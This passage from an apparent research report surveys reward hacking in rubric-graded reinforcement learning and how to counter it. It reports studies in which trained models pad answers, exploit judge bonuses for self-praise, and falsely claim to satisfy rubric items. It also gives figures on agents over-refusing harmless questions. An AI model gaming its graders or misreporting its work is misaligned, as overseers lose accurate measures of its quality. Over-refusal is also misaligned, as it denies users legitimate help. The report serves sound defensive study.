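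Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, never stated the required point, or discussed only something related. A judge of citations could make the last error by accepting a passage that is on the right topic but gives a different figure from the one in the answer.

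A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. In medicine, when the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the model could raise its score by adding material. A transparency rubric that lists caveats, sources and limitations to mention would create the same incentive.

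Other experiments found similar patterns. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) graded a model throughout training with both the judge used for training and one that cost at least 20 times as much per token. On medical questions, the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, while the expensive judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the expensive judge's score fell by about 22 points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training for clinical consultations raised the score for covering relevant content by five points but lowered the score for appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level.

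In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added flaws to the judge, whereas researchers in the previous experiments had to infer them. They gave a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature often accompanied good answers. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

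### Remedies that researchers have tested

In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule against one kind of empty answer that exploited the grader, and each time the model learned another kind.

Using several judges makes an exploit harder to find if the judges make different errors. Suppose an answer has to pass two judges, each of which misses 60% of some kind of unsafe answer. If their errors are independent, both miss it 36% of the time, which is below the 45% at which an unsafe answer beats a refusal. If they miss the same answers, the figure stays at 60%. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models among the common defences. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found similar errors in their two judges, which suggests that a second judge may add less than a designer hopes.

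Another approach keeps changing what the reward measures. In *DR Tulu*, a language model reads the agent's latest attempts and adds new rubric items, including negative ones for faults such as copying. A program keeps the items whose scores vary most between attempts. Updating the rubric this way improved average benchmark scores by up to two points over a fixed rubric. The program drops an item when all attempts score the same on it, so a negative item works only while some attempts still avoid the fault.

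Yang and colleagues left the rubric unchanged but ignored a random 30% or 50% of its items at each step, so that no single item was a constant target. With the 50% version, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the expensive judge late in training was 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% without the method. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method.

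Requiring a judge to quote its evidence can also make it harder to fool. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when the required explanation was missing. The researchers had a judge regrade such responses with instructions to ignore these claims and quote the text that satisfied each item. They used the regrading to measure the problem, but a designer could build the same requirement into the reward.

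Early stopping limits the damage if the designer knows when to stop. The training judge's score can't be used to decide this, because it usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

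Retraining the grader on the agent's recent output deals with the change in style more directly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes this method in WebRL, a system for agents that operate websites, but calls the robustness of judges under long training an open problem. Fresh human labels would be better still, because they don't inherit a model's errors, but none of these experiments collected them during training, probably because of the cost. A small set of labels can also mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge tuned on 15 software repositories agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those repositories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

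### Whose norms a judge applies

People disagree about what counts as harmful, so some disagreements with a judge are not errors. The prompt that Zhan and colleagues gave their judge lists violent crime and weapons as unsafe, but also defamation, copyright infringement, sexual content and specialised medical, legal or financial advice. Read literally, the list makes a detailed answer about drug interactions unsafe, though the same answer could earn full marks under a medical rubric. A search agent for a hospital and one for a school would need different lists.

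The prompts for grading answers and queries both tell the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. This catches more of the dangerous content but also penalises more of the harmless content. On OR-Bench, where most prompts only sound dangerous, the judge labelled 9.7% of the correctness-only agent's answers unsafe. Some of these answers may have been harmful, but penalising any harmless ones during training would teach the agent to avoid useful answers.

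Claude Sonnet 4's 94.3% accuracy means that it usually agreed with the researchers who wrote the labels, not that their norms are the right ones. People in a country with different drug laws, or doctors who treat addiction, might have labelled some of the answers differently. The judge's training also affects how it applies terms like "unsafe guidance", so its developer's choices influence the reward without appearing in the prompt. A designer could ask several groups to label the same sample and publish the prompt along with the cases on which the groups disagreed. Improving the judge's accuracy wouldn't resolve those cases, because they need a policy decision.

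### When the same judge trains and evaluates

An agent that has learned to satisfy a judge will also score well when that judge evaluates it. Claude's regrading of SafeSearch gives a rough measure of this. On WildTeaming, the training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, labelled 1.9% of the trained agent's answers unsafe, while Claude labelled 15.7% unsafe. If both graded the same answers, the training judge passed at least 88% of the answers that Claude labelled unsafe. For the agent trained only for correctness, the corresponding figure was between 5% and 14%.

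This could happen even if the agent didn't actively exploit its judge, because training removes the unsafe answers the judge recognises, so most of those that remain will be ones it can't recognise. Some of the answers Claude flagged may also have been harmless. A developer who relied on the training judge would still have reported a harmful rate about an eighth of the one Claude found.

A judge from the same family as the training judge can only partly replace an independent one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, such a judge also rated answers as less appropriate after training, but the decline was smaller. On about a quarter of the physician-written criteria, it passed answers from before training that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training, that share rose to nearly half.

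### Checks for a trained agent

A developer should regrade the agent's answers from before and after training with a judge from a different model family. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a widening gap suggests that the agent has learned to satisfy the judge used in training in particular.

Human reviewers can find errors that both judges share. Most of their sample should come from answers that the training judge passed, because successful exploits will be among them. If reviewers find 10 unsafe answers among 100 passed answers, the true share is probably between 5% and 18%. A sample of 100 is large enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to rule out a rare one.

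Tests with live web results would show whether an agent still behaves safely outside the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that SafeSearch used for training. Search results change from day to day, so the developer should save the pages so that other agents can be tested on the same ones.

Average scores can hide over-refusal, which shows up when agents are tested on harmless questions that look harmful. On OR-Bench, a set of such questions, the SafeSearch agent refused 12.1% and the correctness-only agent refused 1.0%, but the average helpfulness of their safe answers differed only slightly, at 3.49 and 3.62.

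Swapping the source names on two otherwise identical results shows whether the agent chooses by name. The same test is worth running on the grader. If it scores a claim as better supported when the passage appears to come from a famous site, the transparency reward will train the agent to prefer famous sites.

The developer should compare search rates before and after training, separately for harmful, borderline and ordinary questions. A drop on harmful requests, as with SafeSearch, suggests that the agent has become safer partly by avoiding search. A drop on ordinary questions would mean that it relies more on memory, and a sharp rise could mean that it searches to collect a bonus. The developer can test whether the agent has also learned to handle dangerous material by giving it the same harmful search results before and after training and comparing the answers.
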